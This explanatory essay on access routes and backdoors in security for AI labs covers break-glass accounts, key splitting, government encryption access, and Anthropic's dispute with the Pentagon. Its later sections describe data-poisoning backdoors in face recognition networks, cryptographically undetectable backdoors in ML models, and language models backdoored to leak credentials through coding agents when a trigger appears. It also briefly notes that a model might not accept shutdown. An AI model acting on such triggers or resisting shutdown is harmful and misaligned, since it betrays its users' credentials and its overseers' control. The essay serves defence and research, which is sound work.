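Some alternative ways into a system are no secret, unlike a hidden backdoor, which works only while the system's owner doesn't know about it. Suppose the laboratory's iris camera breaks on the day the company's login service goes down. Without another route, even authorized staff can't reach the checkpoints. A lost key, a fire, a criminal investigation or an AI system that has to be stopped can also create a need for another way in.

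Fire is the simplest case, because a door can open freely from the inside while staying locked from the outside. Most other cases require a way in, and it is hard to restrict that to the people it was built for.

### Break-glass accounts

A break-glass account is an emergency login with very broad powers, named after the glass over a fire alarm. Microsoft recommends at least two for every organization that uses Entra, its login service. Its guidance describes several ways administrators can get locked out, such as a phone network outage that stops them all from receiving login codes. They can also get locked out if their company requires approval to use administrator powers and everyone who could give that approval needs it too.

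Emergency accounts belong to no individual. Microsoft wants each to have a passkey or a certificate, and to use a different login method from the administrators' normal one so that a single failure can't block both. The credentials never expire, and the customer keeps them in fireproof safes in separate places.

Emergency accounts also have to be exempt from the policies that normally block or restrict logins. If a policy requires a healthy company laptop, for example, an account subject to it can't log in while the device-monitoring system is down. But the exemption also lets anyone who steals the account's credentials bypass those policies. Microsoft tells staff to use a designated secure computer for these accounts, but the login policy can't enforce this on an exempt account.

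Microsoft's *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts* goes further and recommends exempting at least one account from multifactor login in case the authentication service fails. However, this could leave a password as the only protection for the company's most powerful account. A company that guards model weights should probably accept a longer outage instead of taking that risk.

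In *Privileged Access Management* (2025), New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, the GCSB, suggests splitting a password in two and putting the halves in separate safes, with strict limits on who can open each. Another option is to register two security keys and put one in each safe. Using the split password requires opening both safes, but either security key may be enough by itself, so the second key protects more against loss than against a dishonest employee.

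Half a password helps a thief, unlike one share of a split cryptographic key. If a password has 16 random letters and digits, a thief with one half has to guess only the other eight characters. There are 62^8, or about 218 trillion, possibilities, which is far too many to try on a login page. But if he has also stolen the password's hash and can test 10 billion guesses a second, he needs at most about six hours.

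Microsoft recommends alerting other administrators whenever someone signs in to one of these accounts. Afterward, a review team determines whether the sign-in was a drill, a real emergency or misuse, and checks what the person did. A company should test the accounts at least every 90 days and whenever its IT staff changes. It should also change the safe combinations regularly and whenever someone with access leaves.

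An alert limits the damage only if somebody responds in time. On a fast connection, a thief could take a compressed copy of a model's weights in about half an hour, so a team that takes an hour to respond would be too late. The intruder may also be able to delete the record, since the account has administrator powers. At SL4, RAND calls for hardware that makes the monitoring logs uneditable, for example by sending them over a one-way link to a separate network.

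RAND is particularly worried about break-glass access. Experts told its researchers that even in systems with many layers of protection, certain people in technical operations, the legal department or law enforcement may have special access, sometimes to all the relevant encryption keys. An attacker who takes over that access bypasses many of the other defenses and may reach material that is otherwise very hard to get. RAND adds that some of these departments know little about technology and are easier to attack. A lawyer with access to everything for answering court orders is therefore a better target than a researcher with access to one checkpoint.

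The company also has to know which accounts of this kind exist. GCSB notes that organizations sometimes have two or three times as many privileged accounts as employees. It warns that an organization without a full inventory may have "backdoor" accounts left over from development or created by an insider or intruder. These can have the same powers as a break-glass account, but the company can only monitor an account, change its credentials or delete it if it knows the account exists.

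### Losing the key for good

At SL5, RAND rules out emergency access to the weights. Its "irrecoverable key policy" allows no alternative access and no key retrieval system for any key that protects them. If someone loses the password or security key, the data are lost forever. The policy leaves no recovery route for an attacker to exploit by tricking a help desk or bribing a lawyer.

A company that loses the only key to a frontier model may have to train it again, which could be very expensive. RAND accepts such losses at this level, where it puts security well ahead of availability. Staff are not allowed to connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to fix a critical fault in a running service.

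Splitting a key makes it harder to steal but more likely to be lost. If two people each hold one share and the company needs both, a 1 percent chance of losing each share in a year gives a 1 − 0.99², or about 2 percent, chance of losing the key.

A different kind of split can reduce this risk. Suppose the key is the number 5. The company picks a random number, say 3, and calculates 5 + 3, 5 + 6 and 5 + 9. It divides each sum by 11 and gives the remainders, 8, 0 and 3, to three people. The first two can recover the random number by subtracting their shares, because 0 − 8 is −8, which is equivalent to 3 when only remainders count. They then subtract 3 from the first share, 8, to get the key, 5. Any other pair can do a similar calculation, but one share alone is equally consistent with all 11 possible keys.

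With this method, the company loses the key only if at least two of the three shares disappear. If the losses are independent, the chance of that is about 0.03 percent a year. A thief still has to recruit two people, but can now choose any two of the three holders instead of needing one particular pair. It is debatable whether RAND's rule allows the third share, which is a spare but doesn't let anyone get in alone.

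Requiring two people to approve an action can also be dangerous. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues repeats NIST's advice to consider this risk where public or environmental safety may require an immediate response. A company could let one person shut down a data center but require two to copy the model weights.

### Government access and the Clipper chip

Police with a warrant can't read encrypted data without the key, and neither can a company that has lost its key. In 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper chip, designed by the NSA, to solve this for telephone calls. The chip encrypted a call but also sent a data field that let investigators recover the call's key. Each chip had its own built-in key, which the government split into two parts. NIST held one and the Treasury Department the other. Investigators with a warrant would read the chip's serial number from the field,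 get both parts of that chip's key, and use them to decrypt the key for the call.

The receiving chip would not decrypt a call unless the field had a valid checksum, a short number calculated from other data to detect errors or tampering. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that this check was too weak because the checksum had only 16 bits. A random field had a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing, so at 38 milliseconds per attempt, a user could expect to find a false field that passed in about 42 minutes. The receiving chip would accept it, but investigators would get a useless key.

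The flaw Blaze found let users keep the chip's strong encryption while shutting out the people the extra route was built for, but it did not let strangers listen to calls. A 42-minute wait was impractical for most phone calls but less of a problem for stored messages. Few people bought the chip, and the government dropped the plan within a few years.

The best-known case against such schemes is *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), by Harold Abelson and 14 other computer scientists and security specialists. It makes three main technical arguments:

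- Many modern systems delete each encryption key soon after use, so that someone who breaks in later can't read old messages. Guaranteed access would require somebody to keep the keys, or a way to recover them.
- Access features make a system more complex, and new features can interact with old ones in ways that nobody has tested.
- Whoever holds the keys becomes a very valuable target. The study points to the theft of data from OPM as a warning about relying on a single institution.

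It also raises the question of which governments would get access. A company that unlocks phones for American police would find it hard to refuse police in any other country where it sells phones.

William Barr, then the US attorney general, gave one of the strongest replies in 2019. He argued that no system is perfectly secure, and that a small added risk to users should be weighed against the harm from crimes that police can't investigate. He was talking about consumer products, not nuclear launch codes. He also pointed out that companies already guard the central keys they use to send software updates to millions of devices.

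That is a fair objection to anyone who claims that central keys can never be protected. But a company might sign an update a few times a month, while police would make requests every day from many places, so more people would have to handle the access system. Intruders can also get into the update process, as Juniper's altered firewall software shows. It is also uncertain how often encryption locks investigators out. The FBI said encryption had locked it out of nearly 7,800 devices in one year, then admitted in 2018 that it had counted wrongly. The Washington Post put the true number between 1,000 and 2,000.

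Other replies propose narrower designs. Stefan Savage, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, suggested in 2018 that police should be able to unlock a phone only if they physically have it, get authorization from its maker, and wait perhaps 72 hours. Nobody could use this to search millions of phones in secret, but it would still expose a researcher whose phone is confiscated at a border if that country can compel the maker to help.

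Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson of the British intelligence agency GCHQ proposed in 2018 that a messaging company could silently add an official to a conversation. The encryption would stay intact, but the app would have to hide the official from the other participants. This would undermine authentication, because users could no longer trust the app to show who can read their messages.

A 1994 US law requires phone companies to be able to carry out court-ordered wiretaps. In November 2024 the FBI and CISA confirmed that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to China, had broken into several phone companies and copied information that was subject to court-ordered requests. A foreign intelligence service could use a list of wiretap targets to learn which of its agents the FBI had discovered. CISA later advised officials at high risk to use end-to-end encrypted messaging, which hides the content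 of messages even from the phone company.

The break-ins strongly support the argument about valuable targets. They do not show that the hackers got in through the wiretap systems, since the hackers also stole other data from the networks. The break-ins are also weaker evidence against a design like Savage's, because a remote intruder would not have the phone.

### Britain's order to Apple

Apple normally keeps a copy of the keys to its customers' iCloud backups. Computer Weekly's *Apple’s appeal to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal over the UK’s encryption ‘backdoor’* explains that this lets Apple recover the data of someone who loses a phone and answer a warrant. An optional setting called Advanced Data Protection removes Apple's copy, so only the user, or a recovery contact they have chosen, can decrypt the data. This is similar to the choice RAND makes at SL5, but it leaves a little more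 room for mistakes.

Under a 2016 law, the British government can give a company a technical capability notice, which requires it to be able to assist with surveillance. The home secretary must consider the notice necessary and proportionate, and a judicial commissioner must approve it. The notice does not authorize surveillance, so investigators still need a warrant.

Apple received such a notice by early 2025. In February it withdrew Advanced Data Protection from the UK, and in March it challenged the notice before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. According to Computer Weekly's *Home Office ‘backdoor’ seeks worldwide access to Apple iCloud users’ data*, a tribunal document from that August described obligations covering iCloud users worldwide, including those without Advanced Data Protection. The tribunal worked from "assumed facts" because the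 government would not confirm that the notice existed.

Britain withdrew that demand after objections from Washington, then issued a new notice limited to users in Britain. In August 2026, Singh reported in *Apple vs UK Government* that Apple had challenged the new notice too. On November 19, the tribunal confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice. According to The News International's *UK tribunal confirms government order requiring access to Apple data*, the tribunal rejected the claim that admitting this would harm national security, but left open how many details should become public.

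The ruling does not cancel the order. TechRadar's *'A victory for privacy:' UK forced to confirm Apple's encryption backdoor order* expects a final hearing in 2027, and Advanced Data Protection is still unavailable in Britain. Apple says it has never built a backdoor and never will. But British customers can no longer use the setting to remove Apple's copy of their keys. A thief who obtained those keys could read their backups despite the legal safeguards, which only limit what British officials may do with the access.

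### Control kept by the maker of a model

A company that supplies an AI model may keep some control over it. This became a legal question in 2026, when the Pentagon, which had been using Anthropic's Claude, demanded the right to use it for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. The government then designated the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage or spy on their customers.

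The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found it undisputed that Anthropic has no backdoor access to its models after delivery. The Pentagon's risk assessment had relied on the opposite assumption. Anthropic can't directly see how the Pentagon uses the model, and it has no technical means of enforcing the two contractual restrictions. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

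On August 27 the court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and violated its right to due process. The court noted that a few days before the designation, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed using a law that would have treated the company as essential to national security.

A federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on September 25 in a separate case about a parallel designation. It accepted, two to one, that Anthropic's influence over its models was a security risk. The majority reasoned that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that the Pentagon could reasonably fear it would do so again to block work the contract allowed. The majority saw no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that the label depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV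 Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

The two courts reached different results partly because they applied different laws. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the law in the California case covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". The law in the Washington case covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product's design or operation, which the majority read as including changes made in good faith. The courts also focused on different kinds of control. One considered a connection to the model after delivery, which Anthropic doesn't have, and the other considered training before delivery, which every developer does.

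In its October request for a rehearing, Anthropic argued that this reading of the law could reach every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The concern is reasonable, since any developer that trains a model to refuse some tasks has the same kind of influence. On November 18, the government asked the full court to reject the request (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing that month. Meanwhile, the Pentagon may keep removing Claude and may bar contractors from using it in their work for the department, but the Washington ruling does not bar Claude from the rest of the government.

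A customer can limit a supplier's influence by running a fixed copy of a model, testing each new version before installing it, and keeping a second supplier ready. These steps don't remove restrictions already in the model, but they make it harder for the maker to add new ones unnoticed.

Some built-in controls exist for safety. Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models, published in September 2026, requires the models to accept being shut down. A credential that can only stop a model is much less powerful than one that grants access to the system, because someone who steals it can interrupt the model's work but can't copy its weights. An interruption could still be disastrous during a military operation, so an order to stop also needs authentication. The operator also needs a way to stop the model without its cooperation, such as revoking its credentials or cutting the power,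 because the model might not follow its training.

### Who can use the route, and who can close it

These cases differ in who knows about the route, who can use it, whether anyone records its use, and whether the people at risk can remove it. Juniper's hidden password is included for comparison.

| Route | Who knows about it | Who can use it | Is each use recorded? | Can those at risk remove it? |
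|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-glass account | The company's administrators | Whoever can open the safes | Yes, and an alert goes out | Yes |
| US wiretap systems | The public | Phone companies, under a court order | By the phone company, not for the customer | No, the law requires them |
| Apple's copy of iCloud keys | The public | Apple, for recovery or under a warrant | By Apple, presumably | Not in Britain since February 2025 |
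| Restrictions trained into a model | The maker, and customers in part | The maker, before delivery | Not in the customer's logs | Only by retraining or replacing the model |
| Juniper's hidden password | At first, only the intruders | Anyone who learns it | Slightly, and an intruder can delete the record | Not until they discover it |

An access route can be unsafe even when the public knows it exists, as phone companies' wiretap systems were. The break-glass account is easier to defend because the company that would suffer from its misuse also holds the credentials, gets the alerts and can delete the account. In the government cases, customers bear much of the risk but have no say in who uses the route or how well it is guarded.

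A company can also limit its break-glass account to repairing the login system and give it no share of the key that decrypts the weights. An intruder who opened both safes might then enroll himself as a researcher, but to read a checkpoint he would still need two people who hold shares of the key. The company could recover from a failed login service in an hour and still follow RAND's rule for the weights.

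## Finding and limiting backdoors, including those in trained models

A company can't guard or delete a hidden backdoor the way it could a break-glass account, so it has to either find the backdoor or limit the damage it can do. In 1984, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed why reading the source code isn't enough to find one.

### Thompson's compiler

A compiler translates source code into a binary, the machine code that a computer runs. It is also a program, often written in the language it translates, so programmers use the old version to compile the new one. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, used this to hide a backdoor:

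1. He adds code to the compiler that recognizes the source code of the Unix login program. Whenever the compiler translates that program, it makes the result accept an extra password that he knows.
2. Anyone who read the compiler's source would notice this, so he adds a second piece of code. It recognizes the source of the compiler itself and inserts both pieces into the new compiler.
3. He compiles the altered source once and installs the binary as the official compiler.
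4. He deletes both pieces from the source. The next time someone compiles the clean source, the installed binary puts them back.

From then on, the source code of both programs is clean, but every newly compiled login program accepts his password. Compilers can retain harmless information in the same way. Thompson gives the example of adding a rule to a compiler that the symbol \v stands for character number 11. The number could be removed from the source code once the compiled binary contained it.

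*Trusting Trust*, a programmer's notes on the lecture, reports that Thompson actually carried out the attack inside his organization. A bug in the backdoor made the compiler grow by one byte each time it compiled itself, and colleagues noticed. The XZ Utils backdoor was also discovered through a side effect. Criminals have used compilers too. *Ken Thompson* (2016), a blog post about the lecture, lists infections of the Delphi compiler in 2009 and Apple's Xcode in 2015.

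### A second compiler and matching builds

Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, answered Thompson with a test that uses a second, unrelated compiler. A company that suspects compiler A and has its source code first compiles that source with the unrelated compiler to produce a new binary, B. B's machine code will differ from A's, but if A matches its source code, the two should compile any program identically. The company then uses A and B to compile A's source separately and compares the results bit by bit.

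If A contains Thompson's code, that code will appear in A's result but not in B's. If the results match, A's result corresponds to its source, unless the second compiler has a backdoor that makes the same change. Trusting the second compiler not to have that backdoor is a fairly modest assumption, because it can have other faults. A mismatch doesn't prove an attack, because a compiler that writes the time of day into its output would also cause one.

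Reproducible builds apply a similar comparison to other software. Several people compile the same source under the same conditions and check that they get identical binaries. This can reveal a change that an intruder made on one company's build server, but not one made by a corrupted compiler that everyone uses. The builders also have to start from the right source. People who built XZ Utils from its packaged release could have produced identical binaries that all contained the backdoor, because the line that activated it was in the package but not in the public source.

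The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) recommends both methods for the software that prepares trained models for use. Without them, a corrupted build system could reinsert a backdoor already removed from the model.

### Signatures, logs and hardware

A signature shows that a release came from someone with the maker's key and has not changed since. Signatures would not have helped Juniper's customers, because the altered software arrived in official releases. A public log adds a list of releases that everyone can see and nobody can edit unnoticed. If customers refuse software that isn't on the list, a maker can't secretly send one of them a special version, but someone still has to examine the releases.

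An attestation is only as reliable as the hardware that produces it. Warnecke, Speith and colleagues (2024) built a backdoor that sits entirely inside a chip for running AI models. The model and the software remain unchanged, so checking them does not reveal the backdoor. The talk *When Memory Lies* describes BadRAM, an attack that alters the data identifying a memory module to the computer. The attack bypassed checks that protect memory in supposedly secure processor environments.

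| Method | What it shows | What it takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the source | The written program has no backdoor that the reader recognizes | The reader's skill, and the compiler |
| Second compiler | The compiler's binary matches its source | The source, and that the second compiler lacks the same backdoor |
| Reproducible build | The program's binary matches its source | The source, and any compiler that all the builders share |
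| Signed release | Someone with the maker's key released this exact file | The maker, its build system and its control of the key |
| Public log | All customers can see the same list of releases | That someone examines them |
| Hardware attestation | The device reports that it is running approved software | The chip, its manufacturer and the signing key |

### A face recognition network and a pair of glasses

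These methods are less useful for a trained model because it has no source code that explains its decisions. A company could in principle repeat the training and compare the weights, but this would be very expensive for a large model, and small differences in the calculations could prevent an exact match.

An attacker can plant a backdoor in such a model by poisoning its training data, which means adding examples with false labels. To attack a face recognition network, he might add pictures of various people wearing a particular pair of glasses, all labeled as the researcher. The network learns to recognize her normally, but also to identify anyone wearing those glasses as her. Ordinary tests give normal results because nobody in them wears the glasses.

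*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) showed that an attacker needs little access to plant a backdoor. The attack succeeded more than 90 percent of the time with about 50 poisoned pictures in a training set of about 600,000, or 0.008 percent. The attacker did not need to know the network's design or see the other training pictures, so one dishonest person on a data collection team would be enough to carry it out.

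In *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, Raj, Pal and Arora (2025) repeated the attack with 50 accessories, including sunglasses, hats and fake mustaches. They trained a separate network for each, using about 587,000 clean pictures of 1,283 people.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Poisoned pictures added | 500, about 0.09% of the training set |
| Pictures with the accessory that the network assigned to the attacker's target | 99.19% on average, 87.24% in the worst case |
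| Accuracy on clean pictures, with the backdoor | 98.34% on average |
| Accuracy on clean pictures, network without a backdoor | 97.86% |

The backdoored networks were slightly more accurate on clean pictures, so a buyer who chose by that measure would have picked one of them. Raj and colleagues also built networks that responded only to two accessories worn together. The pair triggered the backdoor 99.95 percent of the time, while one accessory alone triggered it 1.2 percent of the time. However, these attacks used far more poisoned pictures, and the accessories in both experiments were added to photographs digitally.

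One detector searched each network for an accessory, such as a hat, that would make the network misidentify people. It caught 94 percent of backdoored networks but also flagged half of the clean ones. If 10 of every 1,000 networks had a backdoor, the detector would flag about nine of those and 495 clean ones, so fewer than 2 percent of its warnings would be right. Some of the false alarms pointed to real weaknesses, since a clean network can also happen to respond too strongly to an accessory.

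These success rates may not apply to door readers that compare a face with a stored template, because the networks in these experiments chose a name from a fixed list. Daugman's iris code uses fixed filters, so poisoned training pictures cannot change that step. Newer iris programs that learn their features from pictures lack this protection.

The fake-face detector can also have a backdoor. *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (2025) showed that poisoning such detectors can make them classify chosen fakes as live faces, with little loss of overall accuracy. A company that trains its recognition software and its fake detector on pictures from the same supplier therefore gives that supplier a chance to defeat both.

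### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some models can contain backdoors that no scanner can find. In the paper's example, a bank hires a firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can reverse the model's decision on any application by making a tiny change, perhaps in the last digits of the amount.

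"Undetectable" has two meanings here. The weaker one, called black-box, assumes the bank can only submit applications and see the answers. The firm adds a signature check to the model, and an application containing a valid signature gets whatever answer the firm wants. To find such an application, the bank would have to forge a signature. This method works with any model and requires only that secure digital signatures exist. But a bank that could read the model's weights might find the signature check.

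Under the stronger meaning, called white-box, no efficient algorithm can tell the model from one trained honestly, even if the bank has the weights and the training data. The firm can even follow the agreed training procedure and change only the random numbers with which training begins, so that they vary slightly more than they should along one secret direction. Adding that direction to an input triggers the backdoor.

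Anyone who knows the direction can easily check for it, but without knowing it, the bank would have to search a huge number of possibilities. If the model has 1,000 inputs and the direction involves 30 of them, there are about 2 × 10^57 possible sets of 30. The proof assumes that no efficient algorithm exists for this kind of problem. A second version relies on the difficulty of lattice problems, which also underlie much post-quantum cryptography. Most specialists believe both assumptions, but nobody has proved them.

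The white-box proofs cover only simple networks with one hidden layer, not the large networks that recognize faces or write code. Anyone who sees an application both before and after the backdoor's owner changes it can subtract one from the other and learn the key. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that in the lattice version, someone without the key can manipulate the model more effectively than the firm can with it.

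### What researchers have proved since 2022

Three studies from 2026 extended the result to deeper networks, each with its own restriction. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, put backdoors into ordinary image classifiers and hid them under random noise. On one standard image dataset, the attack worked more than 93 percent of the time. Three existing detectors did little better than guessing, averaging 0.12 on a scale where 0 is a guess. However, the classifiers lost 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points of accuracy, which a careful buyer might notice.

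In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) object that this proof compares the backdoored classifier with a noisy copy of the original instead of the original. Their attack strengthens a direction that the network already uses to tell two classes apart. None of the five defenses they tried removed the backdoor without making the network useless. They conjecture that their backdoor is undetectable but do not prove it.

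The backdoor that Bogdanov and colleagues built is undetectable in a stronger sense, because even a tester with unlimited computing power would do only slightly better than guessing. It makes very different inputs produce almost the same output, which would be dangerous in a biometric system that accepts people whose outputs are close to a template. The proof applies only to networks whose first layer is random and stays fixed during training, among other conditions, so it does not show that commercial readers are vulnerable.

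Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that a defender can learn to recognize a backdoor's triggers if the attacker could influence only the labels of the training data. The defender needs the model's weights and as many labeled examples as the attacker used. The attacker's training procedure taught the model to recognize the triggers from such examples, so the defender can run the same procedure on his own examples. Getting these examples may be difficult, since the attacker has no reason to share them. The proof also doesn't cover an attacker who edits the weights or tampers with the random numbers.

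### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a defense that removes backdoors without detecting them, and compares it to washing hands without first checking for germs.

Their introductory example is a program that adds numbers and keeps only the remainder after division by some number, say 11. It gives wrong answers for some inputs. To calculate 5 + 4 safely, the user picks a random number, such as 7, and asks the program for 5 + 7 and 4 − 7. The remainders are 1 and 8. The user then asks for 1 + 8 and gets 9, the correct answer, without asking for 5 + 4.

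Suppose the program is wrong on a random 15 percent of its inputs. All three answers will be right about 61 percent of the time (0.85³). If the user repeats this with 101 random numbers and the errors are independent, the most common answer will be wrong at most about 1 percent of the time. An attacker who has corrupted the answer to one particular question gains little, because the user never asks that question directly.

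This method works only for tasks that the user can break into random pieces and put back together. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that it works when the correct answers are close to certain simple functions, such as linear functions, polynomials or shallow decision trees. Nobody has shown that face recognition is such a task.

More practical methods offer weaker guarantees. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) removes the parts of a network that stay inactive on clean inputs, because a backdoor may use them, and then retrains the rest. Eggen and colleagues' attack defeated this and other defenses. Another method adds random noise to each input several times and averages the answers, which can cancel the effect of a small trigger. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can choose a larger trigger.

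A customer can also supply the random numbers for training and require proof that the firm used them correctly. That would block the 2022 white-box attack, but only if the customer already knows exactly how to train the model and is just renting computers.

### Language models that leak credentials

Backdoors in language models matter for access control because AI agents now handle passwords, keys and tokens. Many companies use open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. *How abliterated models can get you pwned*, published by the security company ProjectDiscovery in October 2026, describes a modified version of Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When a trigger phrase appeared, the modified model leaked a project's credentials through OpenAI's coding tool Codex. According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*,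 building the modified model took only a public dataset and a rented graphics processor.

BadEngram, an attack developed by Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe, changes only a built-in memory that some newer models use to look up what they learned. *BadEngram* (2026) reports that, in a controlled test, the backdoor worked on 96.6 percent of inputs with the trigger and activated by mistake on 0.1 percent of similar inputs without it. The main weights remained unchanged, so a company that checked only those would have missed the backdoor. Turning off the memory reduced the attack's success rate to at most 0.32 percent.

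Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner for language models that contain backdoors. Such a model often memorizes its trigger and, when the trigger appears, largely ignores the rest of the prompt. The scanner relies on both traits as it extracts memorized text and tests suspicious phrases. *В Microsoft создали сканер для обнаружения бэкдоров в LLM* (2026), in the Russian security magazine Xakep, notes that the scanner needs the model's files and may miss backdoors whose effects are less predictable.

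Some triggers consist of many small cues in the context rather than a single phrase. In AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a researcher planted the same backdoor in five open models using this kind of trigger. This trigger was harder to train, but it left no fixed text to search for.

Microsoft and Nvidia advise companies to verify where a model came from before testing how it behaves. A signature on the complete file would reveal a later change like ProjectDiscovery's or BadEngram's, but not a backdoor the original developer put there. A company can also keep credentials away from the model by having a separate program hold the key and attach it to approved requests. A backdoored agent may still misuse its access during a task, but it can't send the key to anyone.

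### Two independent layers

If a company can't rule out a backdoor in a product, it can add a second product that the attacker also has to defeat. Thiergart and colleagues apply this to the links between SL5 sites, following an NSA principle called the "Rule of Two". Each message passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers, one after the other. An attacker with a backdoor in one device still can't read the message, because the other device also encrypts it.

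Suppose an attacker has a 1 percent chance of having a backdoor in each of two devices, placed in series so that he has to get through both. If the two chances are independent, his chance of having both backdoors is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. If the company instead put the devices on separate links carrying the same data, either backdoor would be enough, and his chance would rise to 1 − 0.99², or about 2 percent.

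Now suppose both devices contain the same random number generator. Let *s* be the chance that the attacker has a backdoor in the generator, and *a* the chance that he has one in the rest of each device. His chance of defeating both devices is:

*s* + (1 − *s*) × *a*²

In the table, his chance of defeating each device by itself is always 1 percent. Only the share that comes from the common generator changes.

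| Chance of a backdoor in the shared generator | Chance of defeating both devices |
|---|---|
| No shared generator | 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 0.11% |
| 0.5% | 0.50% |
| 1% | 1% |

Even a 0.1 percent chance of a shared backdoor makes the pair about 11 times as risky as two independent devices. Adding a third device with the same generator would hardly help, because the total risk can't fall below *s*, the chance of a shared backdoor.

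Products from different brands can share the same flaws. Other companies sell versions of ZKTeco's biometric terminal, so a laboratory could buy two brands and get what is essentially the same device. Two suppliers that followed the Dual_EC_DRBG standard and used its published points would have shared its trapdoor. A buyer needs to know which chips, software libraries and random number generators each product contains, and who manages it. If one administrator account can change the settings of both devices, an attacker needs only that account to get past both.

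Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether even several certified encryption devices in a row can protect a long-distance link from the most capable states. Such a state might have leverage over the suppliers, and inspecting the parts would not reveal this.

### Separate duties and outbound limits

Staff can be a shared component too. Jia Tan could both change the XZ Utils code and build its releases. A company can instead have one person write a change, another review it, and a system that neither controls build and sign the result. At the laboratory, the employee who enrolls irises should not also be able to grant access to the weights. Someone else should run the system that records both actions, because an administrator who can edit the log can hide a backdoor's use.

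If all these layers fail, a limit on the rate of outgoing data still slows the theft of weights, but keys and passwords are too small for it to protect. A 256-bit key would pass through RAND's 12.7-kilobit-per-second connection in about 0.02 seconds. To protect keys and passwords, the company has to restrict where its machines can send data and replace credentials often enough that a stolen one soon stops working.
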